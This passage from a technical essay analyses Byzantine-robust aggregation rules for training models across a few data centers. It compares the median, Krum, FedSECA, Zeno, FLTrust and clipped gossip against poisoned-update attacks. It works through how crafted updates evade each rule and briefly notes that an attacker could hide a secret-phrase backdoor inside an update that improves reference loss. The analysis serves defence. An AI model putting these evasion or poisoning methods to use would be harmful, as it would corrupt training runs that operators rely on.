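However, the formula mistakenly divides by all n workers, although only the n − m honest ones follow the bell curve. Dividing by the number of honest workers instead gives z = 0 at three and five sites and −0.43 at four. A benchmark that used the corrected formula at three or five sites would have the attacker send the estimated honest mean. At three sites, if the estimate were exact, the median would then return the honest average, and the attack would improve the result.

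Even z = 0.43 greatly understates the danger. It shifts the three-site median by about 0.21σ on average, compared with 0.56σ for a very large value. The formula is designed to make the bad value itself the median, but with so few sites the attacker does better by sending an extreme value, so that the median is the highest honest value.

Benjamin and colleagues had the same problem when they tested their method, FedSECA, on small groups of institutions. They found the usual formula ineffective with so few clients, so they set z to about 1 instead. With normally distributed noise, that would shift a three-site median by about 0.41σ. A rule's good score against this attack in a small group therefore means little unless the experimenters say how they chose z.

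### Experiments with five to seven clients

FedSECA's tests are among the closest to the range of two to five sites. Benjamin and colleagues trained image classifiers with two bad clients out of five on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories), out of seven on satellite images, and out of six on pictures of skin lesions. The clients' data differed, and each client trained for a full pass over its own data before sending its model. On CIFAR-10, that means roughly 150 steps between exchanges, similar to DiLoCo.

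The table gives F1 scores for the five-client experiment. An F1 score combines the rates of false alarms and missed cases, and a perfect classifier scores 1. "Small shift" is the attack from *A Little Is Enough* with z near 1, and "reversed average" sends the honest average multiplied by about −1.3. The last column covers all seven attacks and the run with no attack.

| Rule | Small shift | Reversed average | Copied update | Scaled update | No attack | Mean of all eight |
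|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| Krum | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| Geometric median | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.89 | 0.31 |
| Centered clipping | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| FedSECA | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

Every rule in the table except FedSECA scored 0.05 or less under two further attacks. One attack moves every weight against the honest direction, and the other recalculates its strength in each round.

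Some of these failures come from using the rules outside their limits. Krum's original guarantee requires at least seven participants to tolerate two bad ones. With five clients and f = 2, it scores each update by its single nearest neighbor, so two attackers who send nearly the same vector can make it choose one of theirs. The trimmed mean's collapse under scaled updates suggests that it removed too few values. With f = 2, it would have removed two values from each end and left the median, which scaled updates can't push outside the honest range.

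Bucketing also did badly. Centered clipping had a mean score of 0.32 with random buckets and 0.46 without them. If bucketing randomly splits five clients, two of them compromised, into two pairs and a single, the compromised clients land in different buckets 80% of the time and corrupt two of the three buckets.

FedSECA has clients vote on the sign of each weight's update. A client's vote counts for more if the signs in its update tend to agree with those of the other clients. The method limits the size of each value, keeps only the largest tenth of each client's values, and averages those that agree with the winning sign. When Benjamin and colleagues left out the step that discards small values, the score under the small-shift attack fell from 0.72 to 0.02. This fits the calculation above, in which small biases do the most damage where the true gradient is also small.

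The rankings differed on the other two datasets. On satellite images, where the clients fine-tuned a pretrained model, FedSECA averaged 0.95 and a method that detects and removes suspicious clients averaged 0.92. On skin lesions, FedSECA averaged 0.52, barely ahead of another robust rule at 0.51, while plain averaging reached 0.44.

These experiments don't test the momentum remedy properly, because the clients reset their optimizers after every pass and so carried no momentum from one exchange to the next. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* tested it in more than 7,500 runs, but with 15 or 25 workers. With five bad workers and β = 0.99, the rules covered by its proof came close to the accuracy of training without attackers in every scenario shown. Without momentum, the small-shift attack did serious damage.

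Newer work doesn't necessarily study smaller groups. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025) let the server learn how much weight to give each client. They measured accuracy on handwritten digits with 200 clients, 40% of them malicious, and used ten clients to plot how the weights changed. In the strictest setting, the method excludes f clients and weights the rest equally. With three sites and f = 1, a compromised site that avoided exclusion would therefore have half the total weight.

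These tests differ greatly from pretraining a language model. The CIFAR-10 network in the FedSECA tests has 11.2 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as the 12-billion-parameter model that Google trained across four regions. The classifiers choose among about ten labels and see the same images up to a hundred times, whereas a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens and usually sees most of its text only a few times. The attacks mainly try to ruin overall accuracy, and the operator of a large run would notice that damage in the loss. A slow bias that leaves the loss almost unchanged would be harder to detect, and these scores don't measure it.

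## What does a robust rule cost when every site is honest?

In most runs, every site will probably be honest in every round. A robust rule then has nothing to protect against, but it still discards values that the plain average would have used. How much this hurts training depends on how noisy the updates are and how much the sites' data differ.

### The noise that averaging would have removed

Suppose each site sends the same true gradient plus independent noise, with variance σ² in each weight. The plain average of n sites then has variance σ²/n. The efficiency of another rule is

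efficiency = (variance of the plain average) / (variance of the rule's output)

At 50% efficiency, the output is as noisy as a plain average of half as much data.

If the noise is normal, the median of three is 74% as efficient as the plain average. With σ = 1 and a true gradient of 0, the expected squares of the three values add up to 3, and sorting the values doesn't change that sum. The lowest and highest each have an expected square of 1 + √3/(2π), or about 1.276, which leaves the median with a variance of 1 − √3/π, or about 0.449. The plain average has variance 1/3, so the efficiency is 0.333/0.449. The other rows come from standard tables for sorted normal values.

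| Sites | Rule | Variance of output | Variance of plain average | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Median | 0.449 | 0.333 | 74% |
| 4 | Median (average of middle two) | 0.298 | 0.250 | 84% |
| 5 | Median | 0.287 | 0.200 | 70% |
| 5 | Trimmed mean, f = 1 | 0.227 | 0.200 | 88% |

Under the median rule, adding an honest fifth site to four barely reduces the noise. With two sites, the median is the same as the plain average, so it is no noisier.

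The error formulas of Yin and colleagues don't show these losses, because they leave out constant factors.

The normal curve is a reasonable assumption because each site averages over many examples. The median does better when the noise has heavier tails. For the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and long tails, the median of three is slightly more efficient than the average (104%).

### Rules that compare whole updates

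Krum keeps one of the five updates. A single update has variance σ² and the average of five has σ²/5, so Krum's efficiency is 20% unless the update it selects is unusually accurate. In a model with one or two weights it often is, because Krum tends to select updates near the middle. With millions of independently noisy weights, all the honest updates are almost equally far from the true gradient and from one another, so there is no central update to select and the efficiency falls towards 20%.

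MultiKrum with m = n − f drops only one update when f = 1. By the same reasoning, its efficiency is about 67% at three sites, 75% at four and 80% at five, in each case slightly lower than that of the median or trimmed mean. Bareilles and colleagues cite several experiments in which MultiKrum trained faster than Krum, which is consistent with these efficiencies.

When every site is honest, the geometric median performs almost as well as the plain average. Three updates at equal distances from one another form an equilateral triangle, whose center is both their geometric median and their average. The geometric median's drawback, described earlier, appears under attack. Centered clipping also returns the plain average if every update lies within its clipping radius.

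The five-client image experiment described earlier fits this pattern. Without an attack, Krum did worse than the plain average, and the geometric median matched the average.

### From noise to compute

Noise is only one of the things that limit progress, so a run with an efficiency of 74% doesn't necessarily waste 26% of its computing. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) defines the critical batch size as the point beyond which larger batches give a significantly worse loss for the same number of training tokens. A larger batch saves many steps when the batch is well below this size, because noise then limits progress, but well above it the extra data mostly repeat what the batch already contains.

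*Power Lines* (2025) calculates the critical size B_crit by dividing the fewest tokens that could reach a given loss by the fewest steps that could reach it. On the usual curve relating tokens to steps, a run with batch size B needs a number of steps proportional to 1 + B_crit/B. A rule with efficiency e makes the update as noisy as if the batch had size eB. As a share of the original number of steps, the run therefore needs

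extra steps = (1/e − 1) / (1 + B/B_crit)

| Rule | Batch far below critical | Batch at critical | Batch four times critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, 3 sites | 35% | 17% | 7% |
| Median, 4 sites | 19% | 10% | 4% |
| Median, 5 sites | 43% | 22% | 9% |
| Trimmed mean, 5 sites | 14% | 7% | 3% |
| Krum, 5 sites, many weights | 400% | 200% | 80% |

The first column gives the upper bounds. For the three-site median, 35% more steps means that 26% of the longer run's computing is waste.

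*Power Lines* cites a formula, fitted to a model with 302 million parameters, that gives the critical batch size as 22.91 · D^0.47 tokens for a run on D tokens. A trillion-token run would then have a critical size of about 10 million tokens. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes experiments whose batch size was the formula's value, reduced by 20% and rounded down to a power of two. The resulting batch is between 40% and 80% of the critical size, and in that range the three-site median would need 19% to 25% more steps.

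These estimates assume that sites exchange gradients at every step, so they are only a rough guide for DiLoCo. If outer gradients are nearly at right angles to each other and their values are roughly normally distributed, the median of three is about 16% longer than the average, so the operator might have to lower the outer learning rate.

Momentum at each site, which counters slow attacks, also reduces the extra variance that builds up over many rounds from using the median instead of the average. With strong momentum, the sites' messages and their average change slowly from round to round. The gap between the median and that average changes faster, so more of it cancels over time. With three sites, normally distributed noise and β = 0.9, the median's extra variance over many rounds falls from 35% to at most 12%. This may partly explain why momentum let robust rules match plain averaging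 in the attack-free experiments by Ruan and colleagues.

### Preparing for a bad site that isn't there

If the sites' data differ, a robust rule can err in the same direction every round, and larger batches don't help. Suppose three honest sites have gradients of −1, −1 and 2 for some weight. The average is 0, so the weight is already where it should be. The median is −1, so training moves the weight in a direction that lowers the first two sites' loss and raises the third's. Karimireddy and colleagues showed that existing rules can fail to converge on such data even with no Byzantine participants.

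Yang, Shi and Li (2025) proved in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning* that a rule's worst-case error in an honest run grows with the number of bad workers it can tolerate. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* covers both overestimates and underestimates of the number of bad participants. For a rule set to tolerate f̂ bad participants when f of the n are bad, the paper's lower bound on κ, quoted earlier for replicas, is f̂/(n − f − f̂). If f̂ is less than f, κ may be unbounded.

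With three sites, f̂ can only be 0 or 1. The table shows the worst squared error as a multiple of the variance between honest sites.

| Setting at three sites | No bad site | One bad site |
|---|---|---|
| f̂ = 0 (plain average) | 0 | No limit |
| f̂ = 1 (median) | 1/2 | 1 |

The median reaches the lower bound in both columns. When every site is honest, its worst case at three sites is the values −1, −1 and 2, where the squared error is 1 and the variance is 2, a ratio of 1/2. The corresponding worst-case ratios are 1/3 for the median at four sites, 1/4 for the trimmed mean at five, and 2/3 for the median at five, which is designed to tolerate two bad sites.

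The paper also proves that, for some losses, the average squared gradient can't settle below f̂G²/(n − f − f̂), which is G²/2 for three honest sites with f̂ = 1. Its upper bound, 90κG², is far higher, but it applies when sites take many local steps between exchanges. The upper bound assumes exact local gradients and no outer momentum. Both bounds are close to zero if the company shuffles its data.

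But shuffling can't ensure that a rare token appears at every site in the same round. Many models have a separate input table with a row of weights for each token, which receives a gradient only when that token is in the batch. If a token appears at just one of three sites, the other two send zeros for its row and the median is zero, whereas the plain average would keep a third of that site's gradient. If a token appears at each site in one round out of ten on average, the median is zero in about 90% of the rounds in which the token appears anywhere. With batches of millions of tokens, this affects only very rare tokens, but for those the loss is much larger than the efficiency figures would lead one to expect.

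The same paper tested wrong guesses with 16 clients that trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10. The clients took 49 or 98 local steps between exchanges, and the server used a trimmed mean. In the runs with bad clients, four of the 16 sent random noise.

| f̂ | Share of clients | Accuracy, similar data, none bad | Accuracy, very different data, none bad | Accuracy, similar data, four bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
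| 0 | 0% | 80.2% | 65.6% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 19% | 78.3% | 51.9% | 25.7% |
| 4 | 25% | 77.9% | 48.5% | 75.8% |
| 5 | 31% | 77.7% | 47.3% | 75.8% |

The last three rows roughly correspond to preparing for one bad site in five, four and three. Unnecessary protection lowered accuracy by two or three percentage points when clients had similar data, and by 14 to 18 when their data was very different. With four bad clients, preparing for only three lowered accuracy by 50 points, while preparing for five made almost no difference. A three-site run could lose more accuracy than the last row suggests when every site is honest, because a trimmed mean with 16 clients and f̂ = 5 still averages six values, whereas the median of three keeps only one.

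### Replacing the average in language-model training

Researchers have also tried replacing DiLoCo's average for reasons unrelated to attacks. In *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) tried methods designed for merging separately fine-tuned copies of a model. They trained 178-million-parameter language models with eight workers, 30 local steps between exchanges and no outer momentum.

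Several of the methods are spectral, meaning they treat the update to each weight matrix as a sum of independent directions, each with a strength called its singular value.

| Method | How it combines the updates | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional training | Averages gradients at every step | 2.881 |
| DiLoCo without momentum | Plain average | 2.990 |
| TIES | Drops small values, then averages those with the winning sign | 2.997 |
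| DARE | Drops values at random and enlarges the rest | 2.993 |
| TSV-M | Keeps each update's main directions and reduces their overlap | 3.160 |
| Iso-C | Adds the updates and makes all directions equally strong | 2.929 |
| Iso-CTS | Iso-C plus directions specific to individual workers | 2.986 |

TIES and DARE were nearly harmless at the mildest setting tested, which dropped 10% of the values, but their losses rose as they dropped more. This suggests that FedSECA, the sign-voting method from the previous section, may do more harm, because it discards 90% of each client's values.

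Iso-C improved on the plain average at every number of workers, by 0.033 with two workers and 0.046 with four. It also gained 0.032 with a single worker, which has no other updates to combine. Most of the benefit in small runs therefore comes from reshaping the step rather than from better aggregation. With Nesterov momentum added, it reached 2.852 with two workers and 2.864 with four, both better than conventional training.

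These methods aim to reduce interference between honest workers, and none of them would stop a bad site. In TIES, larger values count for more in the sign vote, so a site that sends an enormous value wins the vote and its value enters the average. Iso-C starts by adding the updates, so a site that sends an enormous matrix determines both the directions and their common strength. DARE drops some of a bad site's values but enlarges the others.

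Google's system also departs from the plain average, by averaging lengths and directions separately. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports that a 5-billion-parameter model, trained on a trillion tokens with eight learners and no hardware failures, scored 69.8 on text and 58.8 on images, against 70.1 and 58.7 for conventional training. The comparison covers the whole system, but it makes a large loss from the merge unlikely.

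*EDiT* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2024), from Ant Group, comes closer to a robust rule. It drops a worker's outer gradient if its length is more than three standard deviations above that worker's recent average, gives shorter updates more weight, and caps the length of the result. These steps are meant to limit the damage from low-quality text, which can cause sudden jumps in the loss when each worker trains on small batches.

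A 1-billion-parameter model was trained with three safeguards, using eight replicas and 128 local steps between exchanges. On a public dataset, its average benchmark score was 44.8, compared with 44.0 for DiLoCo and 44.6 for conventional training. On a noisier in-house dataset, the scores were 35.0, 34.6 and 34.6, respectively. Removing any one of the safeguards made the model's predictions worse, and removing all three brought back the jumps in the loss. Rejecting outliers can therefore improve a run even when every worker is honest.

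The weighting would help an attacker who sends a short update, though, because each update's weight is proportional to e^(−length). If two honest sites send updates of length 5 and a bad site sends one of length 3, the bad site gets 79% of the weight. Its update would also pass the outlier test, which flags only unusually long updates.

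## Can trusted data, a site's own update or its record replace an honest majority?

An aggregator can't tell from two conflicting updates alone which site is bad, but extra information might help. Suppose site A again sends 0.4 for some weight and site B sends 1.0, but the aggregator has calculated 0.95 from a small clean dataset of its own. Site B is then much more likely to be the honest one, although neither site has a majority.

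Besides using trusted data, the aggregator could use its records of earlier rounds or have two sites repeat the same computation. A site could also prioritize its own work over other sites' work. Some of these methods still need an honest majority.

### Scoring updates by the loss they remove

A small clean dataset held by the aggregator is called trusted reference data. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, use it to try out each update u before accepting it:

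score(u) = ℓ(w) − ℓ(w − γu) − ρ‖u‖²

Here w is the current set of weights, ℓ is the loss on the reference data and γ is the learning rate. The first two terms measure how much the update would lower the loss, and the last one penalizes long updates. The server drops the b lowest-scoring updates and averages the rest. With two sites and b = 1, it keeps only the higher-scoring update.

For a single weight with loss ½w² and a current value of 1, the correct gradient is 1. Xie and colleagues set γ to 0.1 and ρ to 0.0005 in their experiments. With these values, an honest update of 1 lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.405 and scores 0.09. A bad update of −5 raises the loss to 1.125 and scores −0.64, so the server rejects it.

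Suppose the model also has a second weight that has no effect on the reference loss. The honest site sends (1, 0) and the bad site sends (2, 12). The bad update lowers the loss to 0.32 and still scores 0.11 after the penalty for its length. That score is high enough to win, so the second weight moves by 1.2 in a direction the attacker chose. Every rule that relies on reference loss has this weakness, which could also let an attacker hide a behavior that only a secret phrase triggers. An attacker who controls a data center also has enough computing power to produce an update that improves the model on ordinary text and hide the unwanted change inside it.

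The method works well against cruder faults. Xie and colleagues trained an image classifier with 20 workers, 12 of which had flipped labels or reversed gradients. Zeno was the only rule that converged in every such test, and it used just four reference images per round. The server drew the images after the updates had arrived, so no worker could tailor its update to them.

They also argue that a single reference example is enough in theory, but their proof wrongly treats the winning update as independent of the examples used to pick it. Suppose each example z has the loss ½(w − z)², and z varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 10. With the weight at 1, an honest update of 1 and a bad one of −5, choosing by a single example gives the bad update 45% of the time, and the loss rises on average. With 1,000 examples, the chance of choosing the bad update falls below 0.01%. Reference sets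 of that size are easy to obtain, so the flaw matters mainly to operators who take the claim literally.

Their separate bound for sites with different data isn't useful in small runs. With one bad site and b = 1, the bound on the squared gradient at two, three or four sites is higher than any value the assumptions permit.

### Weighting updates by direction

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, compare directions instead of losses. The server calculates its own update g₀ from the reference data and gives each site's update gᵢ a trust score,

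tᵢ = max(0, cosine of the angle between gᵢ and g₀)

It then rescales every update to the length of g₀ and takes the weighted average:

merged update = Σ tᵢ · (‖g₀‖/‖gᵢ‖) · gᵢ / Σ tᵢ

An update that points more than 90 degrees away from g₀ gets no weight, and making an update larger does not increase its influence.

In a two-site example, the honest site sends (1.0, 2.0), the bad site sends (−50, 90), and the reference update is (1.2, 1.8). The plain average is (−24.5, 46). The cosine with the reference is 0.99 for the honest site and 0.46 for the bad one, which is positive because the bad site's second entry has the right sign. After rescaling, the merged update is (0.33, 1.92). This is far better than the plain average, but the first entry is only a third of the honest site's value.

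Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust with 30 to 400 clients. On handwritten digits, a model trained only on the 100 reference examples misclassified 21% of test images. FLTrust misclassified 5% without an attack and at most 6% when 20% of the clients were malicious, so the reference data were much more useful for judging the clients than for training a model without them. Against an attack designed for FLTrust, the rule withstood 60% malicious clients on three of the six datasets and about 40% on the others. In a two-site run with one bad site, 50% of the clients are malicious, which is below the first figure but above the second.

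The reference data must resemble the training data. When 80% of the reference digits came from one class, the designed attack raised the error to 90%. The theorem also assumes matching data, as well as a bowl-shaped loss. Its error bound holds for any number of bad clients, but it contains the factor

√(2(d · ln 6 + ln(3/δ)) / N)

for a model with d weights, N reference examples and a failure probability of δ. For the 12-billion-parameter model that Google trained across four regions, this factor falls to 1 only with about 43 billion reference examples. The bound doesn't improve with more honest sites, so it can't show that using the sites is better than training on the reference data.

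A more practical problem is that Google found the outer gradients of different learners to be nearly at right angles, so an honest site may earn a trust score close to zero. Suppose the cosine between two honest outer gradients is 0.05. An attacker who can estimate the direction that honest updates share can earn the same score with only 22% of its vector's length in that direction. It can then put a component of 97% of the length in a direction of its choice and still get half the weight in a two-site run.

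### Using the reference only where the sites disagree

A reference gradient computed from a small dataset is noisy, and the noise adds up over millions of weights. *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) limits this problem by using the reference gradient in only a few directions.

Their server finds the p directions in which the sites' updates vary most. While the variance there is suspiciously large, it removes updates that stick out in those directions. It then combines what remains:

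merged update = P · g₀ + (I − P) · (average of the remaining updates)

P keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the p directions, and I − P keeps the rest. The reference gradient therefore determines the aggregate in the directions where the sites disagree most, and the sites determine it in all the others.

The method assumes that all data come from the same source and that the attacker knows the algorithm and every site's gradient but not the reference data. If a share α of the participants is honest, each with n examples, and the server has N reference examples, the error is of the order of

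(σ/√α) · (1/√N + 1/√n)

when the choice of bad participants is random. Here σ² bounds the variance of one example's gradient in any direction. A matching lower limit shows that no method can improve on this order in general. Unlike the bounds for Zeno and FLTrust, it doesn't grow with the number of weights. However, it requires the number of participants to be at least of the order of d/α, which means billions of sites for a large language model.

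In the experiments, 400 of 500 workers were bad and the server had 50 clean examples. The method did about as well as Zeno on a regression problem with 20 weights, and better with 50 and 100 weights. It also generally did better than Zeno on handwritten digits, using a network with one hidden layer of 32 units.

The published guarantee doesn't cover two sites, but the formula works well with two sites. Two updates differ in only one direction, so the operator can set p to 1 and skip the removal step. The merged update is then the point closest to g₀ on the line through the two updates. In the example above, that point is (1.14, 1.76).

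The honest update lies on this line, so the best point on the line is at least as close to the true gradient as the honest update is. The server uses the reference data only to locate that point, so only their noise along the line adds error, however many weights the model has. The expected squared error is therefore at most that of the honest site alone plus σ²/N. With more sites, the server would take the closest point in the flat space that contains all their updates. The same argument holds as long as at least one site is honest, with σ²/N multiplied by n − 1 for n sites.

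This doesn't stop the attack described earlier for Krum. If s is the noise in each weight of an honest update, the bad site sends an estimate of the true gradient plus a shift of length s√d, which puts it about as far from the true gradient as the honest update. The closest point is then about halfway between the two updates and includes half the shift. For a million weights, that is 500s per round, compared with 564s under the three-site median. So a two-site run with good reference data can get roughly the same protection as a three-site run without reference data, although the attacker could put the whole shift into one weight, which the median prevents.

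The rule also adds little noise when both sites are honest. With a million weights and a reference set a thousandth the size of a site's batch, its variance is about 0.2% higher than that of the plain average. These figures assume that the data is shuffled and that sites exchange gradients at every step. If they exchanged outer gradients instead, the reference machine would have to run as many local steps as the sites, and training on a small dataset might take its weights along a different path.

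### Who guards the reference data?

All these methods replace trust in a majority with trust in one machine and one dataset. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that FLTrust may fail if the reference data are poisoned, which could happen if the operator collects them from the internet or an insider tampers with them. They suggest having employees write and label a small set. Google asked its employees to type on their phones for a similar purpose. A company can check a thousand documents by hand, though not a whole pretraining corpus.

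If one of two sites hosts both the aggregator and the reference data, an intruder there controls the run. With a 1% chance of compromise at each site, a perfect aggregation rule hosted at one of them would cut the chance of losing the run from about 2% to 1%. To do better, the company would have to put the aggregator and the data on a machine outside both sites, under different administrators, and perhaps use attestation to check the aggregator's software. That machine needs far less computing power than a training site, but it has to hold the entire model.

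Keeping the reference set secret is as important as protecting it from tampering. Under the closest-point rule, an attacker who knows g₀ can send g₀ itself, and the server will return it with all the noise of a small dataset. If the reference set is a thousandth the size of a site's batch, that noise is about 32 times as large as an honest site's. Even if the server never reveals the set, an attacker who sees the merged model after every round could gradually learn about it if it stays fixed. Zeno prevents this by drawing fresh examples after the updates arrive.

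### When each site trusts itself

An honest site knows that its own update is honest, even if nobody else does. He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, use this to do without an aggregator. Each site starts from its own model xᵢ and lets the others pull it only a limited distance:

new xᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ · (xᵢ + clip(xⱼ − xᵢ, τ))

As in centered clipping, τ is the longest difference allowed, and the weights Wᵢⱼ add up to 1. With two sites and equal weights, a bad site can move the honest one by at most τ/2 per round.

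The choice of τ determines how much the site gains over training alone. Suppose both sites start from the same weights and their updates have noise s in each of d weights. Two honest updates then lie about 1.41s√d apart.

| Radius τ | Variance compared with training alone | Largest shift by a bad site |
|---|---|---|
| 1.41s√d | 50% | 0.71s√d |
| 0.71s√d | 63% | 0.35s√d |
| 0 | 100% | 0 |

The site cannot get both the full benefit of averaging and full protection. If it trains alone, it also gives up half the computing power of the run. At the middle setting, two honest sites no longer end up with the same model, since each stays closer to its own.

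The theorem of He and colleagues doesn't settle the choice of clipping radius at two sites. It bounds the error in terms of the distance between honest models. With only one honest site, that distance is zero, so the appropriate radius is also zero, which means the site trains alone. *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (2024) objects more generally that the convergence proof relies on a clipping rule that needs information the sites don't have, and that the results are very sensitive to the threshold.

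With three sites, a bad site can send a different message to each honest one. If each site has a weight of 1/3 and the bad site always pulls the two honest models apart, they can stay τ apart indefinitely. If they are already further apart than τ, the bad site can completely cancel their pull toward each other. Where all the sites have direct links, secure broadcast protocols can ensure that every site receives the same message.

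A site can also test other sites' models on its own data. In *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025) describe a method that needs only a trusted server and one honest client. They suggest that an honest client could act as the server. The server uses its trusted data to measure each submitted model's loss, sorts the models into a low-loss and a high-loss group, and averages the low-loss group.

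If the server keeps only the model with the lowest loss on the trusted data, that loss can't be higher than any honest model's. If the trusted loss never differs from the true loss by more than δ, the chosen model's true loss is at most 2δ above the honest models' average. This guarantee doesn't require an honest majority, but it covers only the loss, so it has the same weakness as Zeno.

The team tested ten clients, five of them malicious, with identically distributed data. On CIFAR-10 (the small photographs used in earlier tests), the new method's accuracy was 65% under each of three attacks and 67% without one. The median's accuracy fell to 33% with flipped labels and 2% with reversed updates. MultiKrum matched the new method on the photographs, but with flipped labels on handwritten digits it reached only 50%, compared with 98% for the new method. The attackers worked independently, so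 these tests provide little evidence about a coordinated or patient attack.

The grouping step can discard useful models in small runs. It starts one group from the lowest loss and another from the highest, so with two submitted models it discards one every round, even if both sites are honest. With three honest sites, it keeps only one model about half the time. A site that uses this step to compare its own model with one other keeps the better of the two but loses the benefit of averaging them. It could add their average as a third candidate, which would often be selected when both sites are honest.

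### Removing a site because of its record

In *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li, 2018), the server keeps a running sum of each participant's gradients to catch small pushes that add up over many rounds. It looks for a central sum that has more than half of all the sums, counting itself, within a certain radius, and permanently removes any participant whose sum lies too far from that center. It applies similar tests to each participant's latest gradient and to a second sum, which tracks how strongly the participant's gradients point along the model's path so far.

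Comparing the sites' sums still requires an honest majority, and with only two sites, that means both must be honest. If their sums drift apart, there is no majority to define a center, so the server can't tell which site drifted.

At three sites the method can work, but it needs a long run. Let V be the largest distance between an honest gradient and the true one. The proposed radius for the sums is

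4V · √(T · ln(16nT/δ))

for n participants, T rounds and a failure probability of δ. The table uses n = 3 and δ = 1%, and it assumes that the bad site pushes in the same direction every round.

| Rounds | Radius | Undetected push per round | Effect on the average of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 145V | 1.4V | 0.48V |
| 10,000 | 1,682V | 0.17V | 0.06V |
| 1,000,000 | 18,900V | 0.02V | 0.006V |

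Over 100 rounds, a bad site can push harder than any honest site's noise without being removed. The three-site median is no better over such a short run, since it allows a shift of about 0.56V if V is close to the typical length of the noise. The record is much more useful in longer runs, because the accumulated push may grow only in proportion to √T, much as it does under worker momentum. Alistarh and colleagues prove that the remaining error is the lowest possible for convex losses, up to logarithmic factors.

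The 2018 version of the algorithm has a flaw that matters with three sites. It uses the same radius to find the center and to remove outliers, and the center may be the bad site's own sum. A bad site whose sum is just within that radius of site 1's, on the side away from site 2's, could become the center and cause site 2 to be removed. Doubling the removal radius fixes this but lets an attacker deviate up to twice as far. For single gradients, the algorithm already uses a removal radius twice the search radius.

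Honest sites can also be removed permanently because their data differ. A constant difference between their gradients accumulates in proportion to T, so over a million rounds a difference of 0.02V is enough to remove an honest site. That leaves two sites, and no honest majority if one of them is bad.

### An intruder who moves between sites

Records are least useful when the bad site changes. Suppose an intruder takes over site 1, the server removes that site, and the intruder moves to site 2. Site 1 may be clean again, but its sum still contains the bad gradients and the removal is permanent.

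Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024), in *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning*, compare how many past rounds different methods use. The running sums use all T rounds, while worker momentum uses about the last √T at the setting its theory recommends. Momentum can fail when the set of bad workers changes in about √T well-chosen rounds.

Their own method mostly looks within a single round. The server draws a random number J, which is 1 half the time, 2 a quarter of the time, and so on. Each site sends three averages, taken over 1, 2^(J−1) and 2^J gradients. The server applies a robust rule to each size separately and combines the three results:

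g = g(1) + 2^J · (g(2^J) − g(2^(J−1)))

The random draw makes the combination's bias nearly as low as that of a very large batch, while the average computation per round grows only with log T. If the last two results differ by more than noise from honest sites could explain, or if 2^J exceeds T, the server uses g(1) alone.

The bad sites may change between rounds as often as the attacker likes. The proof still holds if they also change mid-round in about √T rounds. It applies to any rule with a finite κ, including the three-site median, but a majority of sites must be honest at any given time. In a test on handwritten digits with 17 workers, 8 of them bad, accuracy stayed stable even when the bad workers changed every five rounds. Momentum with β = 0.99 failed when they changed every 100 rounds, while β = 0.9 still worked when they changed every 20.

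For a run with a few data centers, the choice of momentum therefore depends partly on how quickly an intruder moves between sites. Strong momentum works better against an intruder who stays at one site, but it recovers more slowly after the intruder moves.

### Repeating the computation

If several sites compute the same gradient from the same batch, the aggregator can compare the results. With at most f bad sites, f + 1 copies are enough to detect a wrong result, because at least one copy comes from an honest site and will differ from it. Correcting the result takes 2f + 1 copies, so that those from honest sites are in the majority.

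*DRACO* (2018) builds a training method on this idea. It has several machines compute each gradient, and each machine combines its gradients into one encoded vector. The server recovers the exact sum of the true gradients from these vectors, whatever the bad machines send. This leaves no bias for an attacker to exploit, but the repeated work uses much of the computing power.

| Sites | Bad sites (f) | Distinct work if copies only detect | Distinct work if copies also correct |
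|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 site's worth | Not possible |
| 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.7 | 1 |

Full correction at three sites therefore takes far more computation than the median, which needs at most 35% more steps than the average when every site is honest. It would take less computation to have two sites compute each batch and the third recompute it only if they disagree. The three sites would then do 1.5 sites' worth of useful work until an attack begins.

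*Coded Robust Aggregation for Distributed Learning under Byzantine Attacks* proposes a compromise in which sites share some of their data and the server still applies a robust rule. In a three-site version, the company splits each batch into three parts and gives every site two of them. Any two sites then have one part in common, which halves the gap between honest updates. The attacker's average shift under the median falls from 0.56σ to 0.28σ per weight. Doubling each site's batch with fresh data would take the same computing per round and reduce the shift only to 0.40σ, though the model would train on twice as much text.

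Repeating a calculation at several sites checks only whether each site did the calculation it was given. If an attacker has poisoned the shared training data or altered the program that every site runs, every site will compute the same wrong gradient.

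## What does authentication stop, and what does a robust rule add?

The defenses described so far deal with a site that sends a wrong update. Most of them fail against an attacker on the network between sites, who can rewrite several honest updates at once. Authentication stops this attack with any number of sites, including two.

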